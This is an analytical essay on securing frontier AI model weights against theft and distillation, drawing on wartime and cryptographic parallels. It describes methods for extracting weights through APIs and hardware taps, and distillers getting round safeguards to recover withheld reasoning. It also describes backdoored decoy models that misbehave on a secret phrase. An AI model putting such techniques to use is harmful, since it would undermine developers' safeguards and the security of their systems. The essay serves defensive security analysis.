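Some people prefer watermarking a model because it is effective and cheap, but a watermark can only identify a theft afterward. If an intelligence agency keeps a stolen model to itself, nobody else can check for the mark. For a developer worried about states, limits on outgoing traffic seem more valuable because they act while the theft is in progress.

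The same study suggests keeping the machines that hold the language model apart from those that send out pictures, sound and video, because stolen weights are much easier to hide in the larger flow of data. By its estimates, a user who watches half an hour of generated video a day, on top of other media, receives almost 40,000 times as much data as one who reads ten pages of text.

### Would decoys help?

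False information has protected military secrets when the enemy could not easily check it. In 1944 the Allies could not hide their preparations to invade France, so they fed Germany false reports that the main landing would come near Calais. Germany also received some accurate reports, but had no sure way to tell which they were before the invasion. Published estimates of how visible stealth aircraft were to radar varied enormously, which similarly helped keep the real figures secret. Checking a stolen bomb design could take months of work with explosives.

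A thief can check whether a stolen model is real by running it. Answering a thousand test questions at 1,000 tokens each takes a million tokens, which an eight-chip server could produce in a little over three minutes. At the rental price given earlier, that costs about $3. A thief with one real model and 99 fakes would have to test about 50 of them on average, for around $150 plus the time it takes to load them. If the developer sells access to the real model, the thief can also compare its answers with those of the stolen models.

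An intruder who could not tell decoys from the real weights might have to send out several files, at 9.3 days each over the ten-megabit connection. But the machines that answer customers have to load the real weights, so an intruder who can watch those machines will know which file to take. Decoys are probably more useful as alarms. Employees have no reason to open one, so defenders can treat any attempt as suspicious.

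A developer could also plant a capable model with hidden faults. A quick test of the model's abilities would probably miss bad behaviour that appears only in response to a secret phrase. A state that feared sabotage might hesitate to let a stolen model run anything important, even if its copy was genuine. This fear would matter less to an agency using the model to find flaws in other countries' software, because its staff could check each flaw themselves.

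### How reassuring is a clean record?

Bengio and colleagues reported a clean record for closed models, but only through December 2025. The break-in at OpenAI shows that intruders were still getting into developers' systems in 2026.

A lack of known thefts is good evidence only if the public would probably have heard about one. Let h be the chance that a theft has happened, as judged before looking at the record, and let d be the chance that a theft would have become public by now. Since none has, the chance that one happened is

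h(1 − d) ÷ (1 − hd)

Suppose h is 30 percent. If d is 90 percent, the clean record cuts the chance of a past theft to about 4 percent. If d is 20 percent, the chance falls only to about 26 percent.

For theft by a state, d is probably low. The developer has to notice the theft, even though its own copy is still there and works as before, and then has to tell someone. In April 2023 a hacker got into a discussion forum for OpenAI employees. According to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, executives decided not to announce it because the hacker had not obtained information about customers or partners. The public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it the following year. OpenAI also reportedly declined to disclose that its agents had hacked a German website in May 2026 (Semafor, *OpenAI implicated in another hack*, 2026). A company might feel more obliged to report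 stolen weights, but it would also have more to lose by doing so. The thief would want to keep quiet too, because a developer that knew about the theft could close the route the thief had used.

Journalists found out about both of those incidents, however, and made them public. Criminals who stole a leading model would probably try to sell it, publish it or demand a ransom, all of which would be hard to hide. The lack of any publicly known theft is therefore fairly good evidence that no criminal group has taken one. It is much weaker evidence about foreign intelligence services, which would have no need to reveal a theft.

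## What does daily use of a secret expose?

The proximity fuze was a radio set small enough to fit in the nose of an artillery shell. It made the shell burst near its target, so gunners no longer had to score a direct hit or guess the shell's flight time. American engineers developed it from 1940, with help from a British circuit design, and the Allies guarded it closely. But using the fuze meant firing it at the enemy, and some shells failed to explode.

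### Rationing the fuze

According to Invention and Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*, the fuze continuously transmitted radio waves, and a nearby aircraft reflected some of them back. Because the shell and the aircraft were moving relative to each other, the returning waves had a slightly different frequency and combined with the outgoing ones to produce a pulsing signal. When the pulse was strong enough, it tripped an electronic switch that set off the explosive. The hard part was making glass radio tubes that could survive being fired from a gun, which subjected them to 20,000 times the force of gravity.

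The cruiser *Helena* was the first ship to shoot down an aircraft with proximity-fuzed shells, hitting a Japanese bomber near Guadalcanal on 5 January 1943. According to *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963), the navy fired about 9,100 proximity-fuzed and 27,200 time-fuzed anti-aircraft rounds that year, and credited the proximity fuze with 51 percent of the hits. Each proximity-fuzed round was about three times as effective as a time-fuzed one.

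Someone could dig up a shell that missed on land, whereas one that missed at sea sank. General Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, and some of his colleagues feared that Germany would copy the fuze and use it against Allied bombers, or learn to jam it. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, the senior British and American commanders, therefore banned the fuze wherever the enemy might recover it. When a dud from a ship landed on Sicily in 1943, headquarters sent a patrol to fetch it, according to Allen's popular history of the fuze.

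By 1944 the US Army had proximity-fuzed shells for most of its guns, but a ban on firing them over land kept most of the shells out of use. When Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London that June, the Chiefs reluctantly let gunners use the fuze along the English coast, where they could fire out over the water. The share of engaged V-1s that the defenders destroyed rose from 24 percent in the first week of the attacks to 79 percent in the last month, although better radar and aiming equipment also helped. Germany then turned its V-1s on the port of Antwerp. On 25 October the Chiefs approved the fuze for use over land, and on 21 December, five days into the German offensive in the Ardennes, they removed the remaining limits.

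Accounts differ on how much harm the ban had done by then. Allen describes an American colonel who broke it on the first morning of the offensive and stopped a German attack, and General Patton later said that the "funny fuze" had won the battle. The US Army's official history, reproduced in the Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*, found that gunners used the shells only a few times before early January and called such claims "grossly exaggerated". Naval Gazing (2020) adds that the Allies had already planned a general release for Christmas Day, so the emergency brought it forward by only a few days. The official history is probably the better guide to this battle. The ban did more harm in the preceding months, when Allied artillery fought without shells that could burst above the ground and hit soldiers in their foxholes.

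The ban kept the fuze from Germany. German soldiers collected fragments in the Ardennes, but nobody pieced them together before the war ended. The Soviet Union still obtained it. Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer who inspected factories for the US Army, stole one from Emerson Radio and gave it to his Soviet handler, Alexander Feklisov, as a Christmas present in 1944, according to Usdin (2005), in *Tracking Julius Rosenberg’s Lesser Known Associates*. The Nuclear Museum attributes the story to the handler, who had reason to make his work sound impressive, but Rosenberg certainly had the opportunity. By the end of 1944, 87 contractors were making parts for the fuze and factories were delivering 40,000 a day, and keeping duds away from the Germans did nothing to reduce the number of people who handled the fuze in American factories.

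An AI model is safer to use than the fuze was in one respect, because its weights can stay in a guarded building while only its answers leave, whereas each shell carried the secret away from its owner. But the Allies could choose where to fire each shell. A commercial model answers strangers all day, and its developer needs many copies of the weights to meet demand.

### How serving exposes the weights

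After training, the developer saves the weights as a file and sends a copy to each data centre that will serve the model. A server there reads the file from storage into its ordinary memory, then copies the weights over an internal connection called PCIe to the accelerators' fast memory. The weights stay in the accelerators' memory while the service runs.

A customer's request arrives over the internet at a public interface, which checks the account and passes the text to one of these servers. The server's accelerators generate the answer, which goes back through the interface. The customer never receives the weights, but the request reaches software running on or close to the machines that hold them.

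*CloakLM* compares this with training, which usually takes place in a few tightly controlled computing clusters and changes the weights constantly. A served model often runs on hardware rented from a cloud company whose staff control the building and the equipment. Its weights also stay fixed, so an intruder can copy one part this week and another next month, and the parts will fit together. Weights can also be stolen during training, because developers save copies in case a machine fails, and a copy from the last few days of training may be almost as good as the finished model.

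Ten million users would need about 230 eight-chip servers, by the estimate given earlier, each with a complete copy of a one-terabyte model. If each of n copies had an independent chance q of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 21 percent for 230 copies. But servers in the same building share guards, administrators and software, so their risks are not independent. If the 230 servers were in ten data centres and q applied to each data centre, the chance would be about 1 percent. The number of separately run sites probably matters more than the number of servers, although a flaw in software that every site uses could expose them all at once.

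Rented hardware also gives an attacker routes that avoid the developer's software. *CloakLM* describes attacks from another customer's machine on the same network, from an accelerator on the same high-speed links, and from a device physically attached to a server. In one earlier experiment, researchers reconstructed neural networks exactly by recording PCIe traffic. Serving software makes theft easier because it keeps weights in large, orderly blocks, so an attacker can work out the model's structure from the raw data. The attacker still needs an unusual position inside the data centre. A frontier model is also spread over several accelerators, so a device that monitors only one would collect only part of the model.

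Confidential computing, which RAND recommended at SL4, helps with some of these attacks. It encrypts the weights as they travel between chips and stops unauthorised software from reading them. But current versions leave the weights unencrypted in the accelerator's memory, because decrypting them for every token would be too slow. Even without that step, confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to response times, and most services don't use it. *CloakLM* proposes scattering the weights around the memory so that a raw copy is scrambled. This would hinder someone who taps the hardware, but not someone who has taken over the server's operating system and can read the map of where each piece belongs.

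Unlike a training cluster, a commercial service has to accept millions of messages from strangers through its public interface, and any one could contain an attack on the software that processes it. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights, whereas cryptographers know that a key can survive 100 million uses.

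### Can someone recover weights by asking questions?

An outsider can study a model's answers without breaking into a server, and those answers can reveal some of the weights. In 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the public interface for less than $20.

The last layer of a language model takes a list of d numbers, h, and multiplies it by a grid of weights, W, to give a score to every token in the model's vocabulary:

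z = Wh

The vocabulary might contain 50,000 tokens, while d, the model's hidden dimension, might be only 1,000 or 2,000. If someone collects lists of token scores for many different prompts, the first d lists can all be independent, but every later one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists therefore reveals d, which developers often keep secret. The lists also reveal W, the matrix that converts the model's final hidden state into scores, except for an unknown d-by-d matrix that mixes its columns.

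The interface let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the most likely ones. By combining these two features, the researchers could work out the complete list of scores, which the interface did not provide. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. OpenAI stopped customers' adjustments from affecting the probabilities it reported, which blocked the cheapest version of the attack.

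The attack recovered only the last layer, a small part of a model. In a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and d equal to 10,000, that layer would hold two billion weights, or 0.2 percent of the total. The earlier layers are much harder to recover because their calculations do not reduce to a single multiplication. OpenAI had offered both interface features for ordinary reasons, and outsiders were the ones who noticed that together they leaked weights.

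Distillation trains a different set of weights to give answers similar to the original model's, without revealing the original weights. AI Frontiers describes it as a way to partly reconstruct a model's weights, which confuses copying a model's behavior with recovering its weights. Closing the leak that Carlini and colleagues found does not prevent distillation, because distillation needs only the model's answers.

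### The distillation campaigns

To distill a strong model (the "teacher"), a developer collects its answers to many questions and trains another model (the "student") to predict them token by token. Many developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the dispute is about secretly distilling someone else's.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their development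 strategy.

American developers do not offer their services in China, so the companies used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that disguise where requests come from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent or odd. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out later in 2025, months after R1. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone could already download. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to look for other evidence.

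Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, is more specific. It describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies, five of which are also on the agencies' list. Xiaomi and SenseTime are the additions, and StepFun is absent. Anthropic gave counts for five of the seven:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | more than 151 million | 1.6 million |
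| Moonshot AI | May to July | more than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | more than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | more than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | more than 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged roughly 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. This helps explain why the agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

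The counts do not measure how much each company learned. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as its own model's. It saved at least some of those replies for training. The forwarding also exposed the customers. Footage of a person under surveillance in Chengdu went to an American company, although the user who submitted it thought a Chinese model was analysing it. Anthropic considered that user likely to be connected to the Chinese military.

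The most valuable material was Claude's written reasoning, because a model trained on it can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic tried to withhold the full text by sending customers a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Another company tested more than 12,000 differently worded requests, found a few that worked and used them in a larger campaign.

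China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded "smears", as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The technique is common, and the American agencies agree that it has legitimate uses, but that does not excuse the use of false identities and stolen payment cards, which Anthropic alleges. Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it has a commercial interest in restraining these competitors. Its account is still more persuasive than a bare denial because it describes particular methods, periods and numbers of accounts.

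### What a student learns

Distillation can transfer skills that the teacher demonstrates in its answers, such as fixing software or solving math problems. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation greatly improved a student model's coding and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The gains extended to dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the answers contained little about those subjects. Independent tests would be useful, since Anthropic wants stronger action against distillation. But the result is plausible, because better general reasoning helps with almost any subject.

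Training a student model on a teacher's answers passes on the teacher's skills but not its safeguards. The developer's filters remain with the developer, as they do when weights are stolen. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training material included refusals, but the company collecting the answers can discard them.

A student model also misses much of what its teacher can do. It learns from answers to questions that someone thought to ask, so a rarely used ability may never appear in its training data. The distiller needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. Unlike a thief who has the weights, the distiller usually has to keep sending requests to the developer, so the developer has a chance to notice and respond.

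Developers can respond in several ways, but each also affects honest customers. The agencies recommend subtly worsening the answers that suspected distillers receive. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets bad answers without knowing why. The agencies also say that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect this. Anthropic now shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the original reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training but also gives users less to check. Anthropic can also require suspicious accounts to verify their identity. None of these measures stops a company from buying old conversations from an intermediary, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

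Better safeguards may push extraction toward less protected models. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. Fable 5's safeguards evidently did not stop everyone, since the agencies say Moonshot obtained significant data from it for its Kimi K3 model.

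### Could developers ration a model?

A developer could allow its best model to be used only where the risk of losing it is low, as the Allies did with the proximity fuze. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This is an imperfect test because Anthropic was worried about the model's hacking ability, not the theft of its weights, but it shows which kinds of exposure a restricted release reduces.

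The restriction seems to have worked against distillation. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its restricted successor, Mythos 5, while seven companies were targeting its generally available models. Anthropic may have missed some attempts, and a distiller could steal an approved customer's login. But an unusually large number of requests is easier to spot among a limited number of known customers, and the generally available models were easier targets.

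Restricting who can use a model helps protect its weights from theft only if the developer also keeps them in fewer places. If ten million users need 230 servers, 100,000 similar users need only two or three, and the developer could put those in one well-guarded building. It gains much less if it serves the same weights to the public under another name. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. This limits who can use the model's hacking abilities, but the weights still have to be wherever Anthropic serves Fable.

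Strict rationing would be expensive for a developer, which needs revenue from its users to train the next model. If it cut its users from ten million to 100,000, it would have to charge each of them a hundred times as much to keep the same revenue. Outside researchers would also find it harder to check the developer's claims. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities using public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Direct access for more researchers might have settled whether the model was better at finding flaws in practice.

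The public would also lose, because a hospital or small software company outside the selected organisations could not use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own systems. Allied soldiers similarly went without the fuze while their commanders protected it. A developer can reduce this loss by selling a smaller model to everyone and reserving the largest for customers it has checked. The smaller model would be less useful to thieves and distillers, but also to legitimate users.

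A temporary restriction seems more realistic for frontier models than a permanent one. It gives the developer time to improve its safeguards and lets defenders use the model first. The Allies kept some restrictions on the fuze for almost two years after its first use in combat, even during a world war. Anthropic put a model of the same class as Mythos Preview on general sale after about two months.

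## Have other copyable secrets in daily use been kept?

Restricting a model's use costs its developer revenue, so the most useful precedent would be a copyable secret that stayed safe in ordinary use. Cryptographic keys come closest. Spies know that the keys exist and who holds them, a copy works as well as the original, and banks and websites use them constantly. Some keys have stayed secret for years, but others have leaked from organisations that specialise in security.

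### Using a key without reading it

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer in a tamper-resistant case that holds a key and performs every operation that uses it. Other computers can send it a few kinds of command, such as a request to sign a document, but no command returns the key in readable form. If sensors detect someone drilling into the case, the module erases its contents.

RSA, the public-key method described earlier, shows why the key can stay inside. The owner publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, in the module. To sign a document, the module takes a short numerical fingerprint of it, H, and calculates

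S = H^d mod N

Anyone can then check that S^e mod N equals H. If N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a fingerprint of 4 gives a signature of 16, and 16^3 mod 33 equals 4. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to work out d from properly made signatures, however many they collect.

An intruder who takes over a computer connected to the module can use it to sign forgeries, but only until the defenders cut the connection. Without the module, the intruder could copy the signing key, and the loss would be permanent.

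It took years to make these devices trustworthy. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, two Cambridge researchers, extracted keys from an IBM module that banks used. They sent it a sequence of legitimate commands that the designers had not expected anyone to combine, so they didn't have to break the case, which met the highest US government standard. The attack took about twenty minutes with the device, an insider's permission to use one command, and a couple of days of computing on a $995 circuit board. IBM then changed the software.

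### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns a web address into the numerical address of a computer. A forged entry could send a bank's customers to a thief's machine, so an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that software can check. Each level's key signs the keys one level down, starting from a single root key. Someone who stole the root key and could intercept a victim's traffic could forge any entry that DNSSEC protects.

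IANA, the part of ICANN that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, publishes its rules for guarding this key in the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The key stays in HSMs at two guarded sites in the United States. To activate an HSM, IANA needs three of seven "crypto officers", volunteers who work for neither ICANN nor Verisign, the company that maintains the root directory. Each officer brings a physical key that opens a safe deposit box containing a smartcard. If each officer had an independent 5 percent chance of being willing to cheat (a made-up figure), the chance that at least three of the seven would be willing would be about 0.4 percent, and they would still have to get at the HSM.

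Another seven volunteers can help to recover the key after a disaster. They hold shares of a second key, which encrypts the backups, and any five shares are enough to rebuild it. The usual way to split a secret like this is to make it the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and to give each person a different point on the curve. Five points determine a curve whose equation goes up to x^4, just as two points determine a straight line, so five people can calculate the secret. Four people learn nothing about it, because a curve through their points could cross the axis at any height.

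IANA does very little of this in secret. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists the people who attend the ceremonies where the key is used: staff from both organisations, the volunteers, outside auditors and occasional guests. IANA publishes the scripts, logs and photographs. It even publishes the PIN for the officers' smartcards, 11223344, because the protection comes from the cards, the safes and the witnesses.

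The root key is rarely used. There are usually four ceremonies a year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, and they typically last three to four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, for a total of at most about 16 hours a year. At each ceremony the root key signs a set of lesser keys, which Verisign uses for the next three months to sign the directory. Computers all over the world rely on the root key's signatures every second, but the key can stay switched off in a safe between ceremonies.

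Replacing the key is slow. ICANN originally planned to replace it every three years, but first did so in 2018, eight years after the key entered service. The pandemic and a change of hardware security module model delayed the second replacement. Staff generated the new key in April 2024, and ICANN published its public half in January 2025. By July 2026, more than 95 percent of the address-lookup computers that report their status had adopted the new key.

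The new key took over on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned, though ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems. According to slides for DNS-OARC, a group of DNS operators, ICANN is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 by marking it so that other computers stop trusting it. IANA plans to delete the old key in April.

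An emergency replacement would be faster but not instant. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* tells volunteers to expect a ceremony within 48 to 72 hours of an announcement. Computers that update automatically would then wait 30 days before accepting a key they had not previously received.

Nobody has publicly reported a theft of the root key since it entered service in 2010. That is a success, given that every intelligence service knows the key is a target. Modest demand may partly explain it, because a spy who wants one person's email can usually get it without the key.

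### Three secrets that got out

In March 2011, hackers broke into RSA, the company founded by the inventors of the RSA method. It sold SecurID, a small device that displays a new six-digit code every minute. The device calculates each code from the time and a secret number called the seed, and the customer's server checks the code by doing the same calculation. RSA kept copies of its customers' seeds.

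The break-in started with emails about recruitment plans, with an attached spreadsheet that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe Flash. Andy Greenberg, who reconstructed the theft for Wired in 2021, reported that RSA had left a connection to its seed store so that staff could prepare customers' copies. The hackers spent nine hours copying the seeds to a server they had taken over elsewhere. RSA's staff were already tracking them, and an analyst found the stolen file on that server and tried to delete it, but the hackers had moved it moments earlier.

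RSA announced the break-in within days, but did not say how much the hackers had taken. In May, attackers used the stolen information to try to break into Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-117. RSA then offered to replace customers' devices, which numbered about 40 million, and its parent company set aside $66 million for the clean-up. The US government published no full review. General Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA, told a Senate committee in 2012 that China was responsible.

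The NSA failed to keep its own hacking tools secret. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them, in files that dated from about 2013. Reuters reported that investigators were examining whether an operative had left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier. The agency had reportedly noticed soon afterwards but had not warned the companies whose products the tools attacked. In April 2017 the group published EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years.

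Microsoft had issued a fix a month before, apparently after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, software called WannaCry used EternalBlue to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least a third of National Health Service trusts in England.

No official account has explained how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. At about that time, the Defense Department's inspector general was reviewing the NSA's security because of an earlier leak. He found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number authorised to move data between its systems.

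A Chinese group may have obtained some of the tools without breaking into the NSA. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that the group had been using versions of them since March 2016, months before the first leak, and suggested that it had copied them from an American attack. A hacking tool, like the proximity fuze, can fall into enemy hands when someone uses it.

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The key signed the digital passes that show a user has logged in, so the hackers could forge these passes. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government accounts too.

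The hackers had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department found the intrusion in June, helped by detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused an outage, and it had no automatic system to replace them.

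Microsoft later moved its signing keys into hardware security modules that replace them automatically. This remedy had existed for decades, but Microsoft had not applied it to a key that could give access to government email. RSA had likewise kept its seeds where ordinary business systems could reach them. These cases show that organisations with the money and expertise to protect a secret may leave it exposed because the alternative is inconvenient, not that hardware custody fails.

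### How do keys differ from weights?

The table compares the root key with the one-terabyte, trillion-weight model used in earlier examples.

| | Root key | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 256 bytes | 1 trillion bytes |
| Work per use | About 6 million small multiplications per signature | Up to a trillion multiplications per token |
| Time in use | At most about 16 hours a year | All year |
| Permitted requests | Sign one kind of record | Almost any text |
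| Remedy after theft | Revoke and replace it | None for the stolen copy |

A key is so small, and needs so little computation, that one modest chip can do the job inside a sealed case. The eight-chip server described earlier draws about 15 kilowatts. Any case around it would need openings for power, cooling and fast network cables, and each opening is something else to defend. (The size of the weights does help against copying over a network.)

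A key also has a much narrower interface than a model. Cryptographers' confidence that a key can survive 100 million uses rests on "decades of trial and error", as Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers. That confidence is not absolute, as the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, notes that "no equivalent body of work yet exists" for running AI models. Nevo is also a senior author of that agenda.

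The gap may be hard to close. A signature is useful even though an outsider can learn nothing practical about d from it. A model's answers are useful because they reflect what training put into the weights, so an interface that leaked nothing about the model's abilities would be worthless to customers. Even if researchers proved that nobody can recover the exact weights from the answers, that would not rule out distillation.

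Revoking a signing key works because the key is useful only if others accept its signatures. A thief with an old Microsoft key can still compute correct signatures, but Microsoft's servers no longer accept them. A stolen model can write software or look for flaws on the thief's own machines, without anyone else having to accept it.

EternalBlue is therefore a better guide to what could happen with stolen weights than either stolen key. It was a finished tool that worked for whoever had it, and the NSA could not switch it off. Defenders could only fix vulnerable computers. A developer whose model was stolen could similarly use its own copy to find and repair software flaws before the thief exploited them. WannaCry suggests that many of those repairs would come too late, and they would do little about other uses of the model.

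### Can ordinary AI chips guard the weights?

Confidential computing is the nearest thing to an HSM that a developer can rent today. The weights arrive at the server encrypted, and the server must pass a check called attestation before they can be decrypted. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer's key server releases the key to the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches one on a list of approved software. If an employee of the cloud company altered the software, the fingerprint would change and the key server would withhold the key.

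Current accelerators leave the weights unencrypted in their own memory and rely on access controls to keep other software out. A B300 that encrypted its memory would have to decrypt about eight terabytes a second, and the 10 to 20 percent slowdown mentioned earlier does not include that decryption.

The protected area is also limited to, at most, a single rack of Nvidia's newest accelerators, according to *CloakLM*. Traffic between racks lacks this protection, and a single machine that does not support it leaves a gap.

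The main gap in confidential computing is its weakness against attackers with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that taps the connection between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They recovered attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems and could use them to pass off an unprotected Nvidia accelerator as a protected one. Intel and AMD do not promise to stop such physical attacks. A developer might reasonably accept that risk in a building it guards itself, but a state could bribe a technician or tamper with a delivery.

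Gekker and colleagues add that even advanced versions are not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries, and that they depend on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if compromised. The technology is nevertheless much closer to wide use than its rivals. Microsoft and OpenAI are working on it together, as are Amazon and Anthropic. Chip makers still have no common format for attestation, and engineers struggle to diagnose faults because the system is designed to stop them looking inside. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked the technology fourth in importance among AI security priorities.

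Encrypting the weights also shifts part of the problem to protecting the key. Whoever controls the key server can release the weights. The key to a terabyte file may be only 32 bytes long, so limits on outgoing traffic would not stop a thief from sending it out, though the thief would still need the encrypted file. Developers can at least keep the key in an HSM, where the long experience with protecting keys applies.

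### Scrambling the memory

*CloakLM* (June 2026), the scrambling method mentioned earlier, loads a model's layers in random order and scatters their contents across an accelerator's memory in two-megabyte pages. The accelerator uses a private map to find each page, so the model's calculations don't change. CloakLM can reshuffle the pages later so that pieces copied at different times don't line up. It also fills the connection to the accelerator with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data through it.

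Its developers tested it on models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. Without the scrambling, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a raw memory copy in about eight hours, but with it they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. In a simulation of a known attack on the connection, scrambling cut the accuracy of a small stolen image classifier from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

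Answers took no measurably longer as long as the program reshuffled the memory only once every thousand or more steps. Each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator. Loading took an extra 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, which would add a little over two minutes for a one-terabyte model spread across eight accelerators that load at the same time.

The security result is less certain than the speed result. In the memory test, the simulated thief tried different arrangements of the pages until one produced a known answer. A patient attacker might instead use statistical patterns to work out which pages belong together, because each page still holds about two million weights in their original order, if each weight takes one byte. The meaningless traffic is a weak barrier against a state. It increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, and at that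 rate a terabyte would take less than three hours.

*CloakLM* does not protect against the most familiar kind of hacking, in which an intruder takes control of the server's operating system. Its developers say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. It needs no new hardware and only about 300 lines of code, so an AI developer could try it soon, but nobody has published a test on a frontier model spread across many servers. It makes most sense as an addition to confidential computing, because it protects the memory that confidential computing leaves readable.

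### A sealed box for the whole model

The closest equivalent of an HSM would be what Gekker and colleagues call a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the model's calculations inside. It would have no operating system for an intruder to take over, and its chip would perform only the operations needed to run a model. One area of memory would accept the weights once and never send them out, and another would handle questions and answers. Fixed circuits between the two would carry only what the calculation required. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations.

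The main attraction of a single-purpose chip is its simplicity. Engineers might be able to verify its security mathematically if they design it with that in mind, which they cannot do for a general-purpose accelerator with billions of transistors and layers of software around it.

Nobody has built one, so the size of the slowdown is unknown. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for less than 10 percent. They expect the chip's design to limit performance more than the security features do. A frontier model would also need several of these chips, so the case would have to enclose all of them, or the links between cases would need their own protection.

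Existing standards for tamper resistance do not explicitly cover attacks by states, which might measure a device's power use or radio emissions instead of opening it. The agenda cites estimates of 18 months to four years for developing a case that could resist such attacks. Even a perfect case would not stop distillation, and it would not stop someone from copying the weights before they were loaded into it, because training and testing happen on other machines. A state could also defeat the case by altering the chip's design or compromising the factory, although inspection and attestation would make that harder.

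Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production and intend it only for the most sensitive uses. A chip specialised for one kind of model is also a commercial risk, because developers may have changed architectures by the time it arrives. Governments could pay for early versions, as they did for much secure communications equipment, but developers will train and serve several more generations of frontier models on ordinary accelerators first.

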